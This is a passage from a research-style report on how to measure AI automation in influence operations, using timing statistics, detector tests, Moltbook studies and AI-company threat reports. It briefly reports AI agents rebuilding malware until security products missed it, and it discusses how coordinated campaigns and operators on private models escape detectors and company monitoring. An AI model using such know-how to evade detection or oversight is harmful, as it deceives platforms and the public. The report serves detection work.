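| Recovery time after bans | Platforms | No published average | A network regains 90% of its activity within a day, three times in a row | Reserve accounts, bans that missed part of the network |
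| Messages revised from results without a person | AI companies | No confirmed live case | An agent makes ten successive revisions to a live campaign | A person picks the changes, or an ad platform's own software does |
| Staff, hiring and budgets | Leaks, courts, job ads | 300 operators claimed in one Chinese province | Two organizations halve their operators while output and audience hold for a year | Budget cuts, outsourcing |

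The number of accounts per operator is easy to inflate. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, claimed 1.5 million agents. Security researchers cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could have raised that ratio with a few lines of code.

Fast replies can also be misleading. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that the median first comment on a Moltbook post came after 55 seconds, but nearly two-thirds of the comments they classified had no argumentative connection to the post. A response to a news event should count only if it is about the event and the event was unexpected, since anyone can prepare posts for an election result. The French agency's sites published matching articles within three minutes of one another,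 but nobody has reported how long after the news they appeared.

To detect standing instructions, an AI company can compare how often a person gives an order with how much the model then does. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes ways to identify AI systems acting outside human control, describes a stop-and-start rhythm when a person directs an AI, because the person waits for each result before giving the next command. Outsiders may see a weaker sign in a sudden change of behavior across hundreds of supposedly unrelated accounts, which could point to a shared instruction file unless the platform had just changed its own rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that agents' behavior shifted immediately when a strict rule changed.

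### What timing shows

Post timing is attractive evidence because researchers can collect it without private data. Li measured regularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Gaps of one, one and ten hours also average four hours but score about 1.06. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign that an agent was running on its own schedule, and one above 1 as a sign that a person was prompting it. By that rule, 15.3 percent of 9,838 agents were autonomous and 54.8 percent were under human influence.

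The second half of the rule, that irregular timing indicates a person's involvement, is doubtful. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running at the end of their study. The busiest took 58,995 actions, typically 0.012 seconds apart, which no person could do. They counted comments as well as posts, while Li counted only posts, so the results aren't directly comparable. But an agent's timing can be irregular without a person deciding when it acts. *Autoreflection* (2026) mentions replies to other users, usage limits and an owner's laptop shutting down as causes. Irregular timing is therefore only weak evidence of a person, though perfect regularity around the clock is still good evidence of automation.

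For office hours, *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) uses posting-hour entropy, which measures how evenly activity is spread over the day:

*H = −Σ pₕ × log₂ pₕ*

Here *pₕ* is the share of activity in hour *h*. Activity spread evenly over an eight-hour shift scores 3, and activity spread evenly over 24 hours scores about 4.6. A high score for posts proves little about an influence operation, since the Bangladeshi system queued its videos months ahead and the Internet Research Agency had night shifts. The times when people instruct the model are better evidence. OpenAI noted, for example, that the users who drafted the consultation emails to American officials were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. If replies to new events kept coming during a long national holiday while no instructions arrived, the staff were probably not needed for that work.

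Interruptions could provide a similar test, but the one large example is hard to interpret. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach. Li reports that agents under human influence returned first, and takes this to confirm the timing rule. But Li also writes in the same paper that scheduled agents resumed before the human operators came back. Recovery time is useful evidence about labor only if investigators know who or what restored the accounts.

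### Revisions and staffing

People still seem to do most of the testing and revising of messages. According to OpenAI, the Chinese contractor behind the data center campaign planned repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences. In the campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, one YouTube channel posted a video under a Japanese hashtag on November 6, 2025, and again under a more idiomatic version on November 18. The twelve-day gap suggests that a person made the change, since software could have made it sooner, but OpenAI could not see who made it or why.

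Hackers have already automated the cycle of testing and revising their work. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and kept rebuilding it until the products no longer detected it. AI agents running influence operations don't have such a clear signal of whether a change worked.

Researchers outside the AI companies can at least see changes in how accounts behave. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) cites evidence that coordinated accounts adjust their timing and language to resemble real communities, and proposes using such changes to find the accounts. This method could show that an operation adapts, but not whether a person directed the changes.

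An operation can shrink its payroll without reducing human work by replacing employees with people paid by the task. AI agents can now advertise such tasks themselves. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where they do this and warned that a job posted through software may still come from a person. It therefore looked for several signs of automation together, such as bursts of posts and reused templates. Each of the five most active software-run accounts showed at least two of these signs.

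### Finding the accounts that belong together

Counting accounts per operator requires knowing which accounts the operator controls. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, tested how well current methods find such accounts. They took real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels and added AI-written campaigns of five to 20 invented channels, so they knew which channels a detector should find. They did not post the campaigns on Telegram.

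Detectors that look for copied text, shared links or simultaneous posting each found only the campaigns that left that trace. A detector that compares the meaning of posts, even across languages, found the busy campaigns almost perfectly. It did much worse on quiet ones, where at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

Lowering a detector's threshold to catch quiet campaigns produces many false alarms. In the hardest test, a setting that caught 80 percent of the campaign's channels also flagged 16.6 percent of the real ones. With ten campaign channels among 195 real ones, it would flag eight campaign channels and about 32 real ones, so four out of five flagged channels would be innocent. The errors were also uneven. The detector flagged 27 percent of the channels aligned with Iran and its allies but only 2 percent of Palestinian and Arab channels,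 though some groups were small.

Ordinary enthusiasm can also cause false alarms. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that memes and hashtags can make people act alike without anyone directing them. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors against real people who post as often as bots do, because comparisons with randomly chosen users make detectors look better than they are. It also recommends testing them on later events and other platforms, where they often fail.

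An operation that persuades people can look larger than it is. In a second experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis also used AI to simulate the ordinary channels, and some of these began to repeat the campaign's claims. The detector then flagged many of them as part of the campaign. An investigator on a real platform could likewise mistake people the operation had persuaded for its fake accounts, which would overstate the automation and understate the influence.

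All the detectors failed in that simulation, mainly because the AI-written channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are. If ordinary users write more of their posts with AI, real platforms may become somewhat more like the simulation. Researchers could therefore find fewer networks because detection has become harder, even if there are just as many operations.

### Whether replacing people changed the results

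| Indicator | Who can see it | Level in 2026 | Change that would count | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic engagement per operation | Platforms | Little or none in most cases | It at least doubles in most of a dozen operations after they automate, but not in similar ones that don't | Undetected bots, elections, changes in ranking, purchased accounts with followers |
| Operations with no existing audience that reach Category Four or higher | Outside researchers | None in the AI companies' 2026 reports got there by spreading from fake accounts | Three in one year, through posts that journalists found and believed | Paid articles, careless editors, help from one famous person |

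Engagement matters most when investigators can compare it with output:

*response = log(engagement after ÷ engagement before) ÷ log(output after ÷ output before)*

Suppose the power cable operation goes from 100 to 1,000 posts a day. If its authentic views stay at 6,000 a month, the response is 0, as expected under the reach view. If they rise tenfold to 60,000, the response is 1, which supports the labor view. If they double to 12,000, the response is 0.3, and both views are partly right. Each post then gets a fifth as many authentic views as before, but the sponsor still gains if the extra posts cost almost nothing.

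One operation's response could easily be due to luck or a change in the news. Investigators would need a dozen or more operations that automated, along with similar ones that did not over the same period. They should also record whether each operation hired influencers or placed articles in newspapers. If engagement rose only in the operations that did, the access view would explain the gains better than the labor view.

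Moltbook is an extreme example of how active a network can look when hardly anything in it gets a response. Its agents wrote 6.7 million comments in 40 days, and 97.3 percent of these received no upvotes. The voters were agents too, and their routine instructions did not originally tell them to vote, so the figure is weak evidence of how people would react.

### One person and 5,000 accounts

Suppose a newspaper reports that one person has been running 5,000 fake accounts. If each account is a persona that needs ten minutes of attention a day, running them all by hand would take 833 hours a day, or about 104 eight-hour shifts. One person with AI would then be doing the work of about 100 people.

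The same headline could describe a much smaller operation. Perhaps 4,500 of the accounts are dormant and 400 are simple bots that repost a main account. Running the remaining 100 personas would take about 17 hours of work a day, so AI would be replacing roughly two people.

Before calling the case a shift in labor, investigators would have to know:

- how many accounts were active in a typical week, and how long they lasted
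- how many of them answered strangers or made other choices that a fixed rule couldn't make
- whether the "one person" was a single login shared by a team, or had contractors who opened accounts and checked posts
- how often the person stepped in, ideally from the AI company's logs

If the answers showed 1,000 or more active personas working for six months with only occasional human help, the case would pass the first threshold. To measure the operation's influence, investigators would also need to know how many real people replied to or shared the posts, and how many had done so when it had fewer accounts. If 5,000 accounts drew the same few hundred replies as 100 had, the operation would have saved labor without gaining a larger audience.

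### If operators move to private models

When operators run open-weight models on their own computers, three indicators are almost entirely hidden from outsiders: the share of output that comes from standing instructions, the hours when people give instructions, and revisions made without a person. Platforms would still see accounts, response times, bans and engagement. Outside researchers could still rate an operation's spread, and leaks would still reveal staff and budgets.

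A drop in reports from AI companies could therefore mean either that bans work or that operators have left for other models. Some operators have stayed despite having alternatives. Two Chinese campaigns about American AI, for example, used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why they had not used Chinese models. If they chose ChatGPT for convenience, they could leave as soon as another model became equally convenient.

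While AI companies can still see some operations, they could publish the number of human instructions per 100 posts or replies, whether anyone approved the output, and whether the model read engagement figures before changing a message. This information would be most useful if it covered every operation a company bans, because a selection of the most novel cases can't show a trend. Researchers could also use it to check conclusions drawn from platform data. For instance, if operations with few human instructions recovered from bans in a distinctive way, platforms could look for the same pattern in operations whose models nobody can observe.

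Platforms could publish the number of active accounts, median account lifespan, recovery time and authentic engagement for each network they remove. Weekly engagement figures would let researchers calculate how engagement changes when a network posts more. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose audited figures on bot traffic, access for independent researchers that protects users' privacy, and an "AI Influence Observatory" to standardize evidence from different countries. Audits matter because platforms have a reason to undercount fake accounts, which can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue.

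Sharing information between companies already helps. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat activity on OpenAI's service. If companies routinely recorded when a banned operator reappeared elsewhere, they could measure how operators recover from bans across services, though they would still miss anyone who had moved to a private model.
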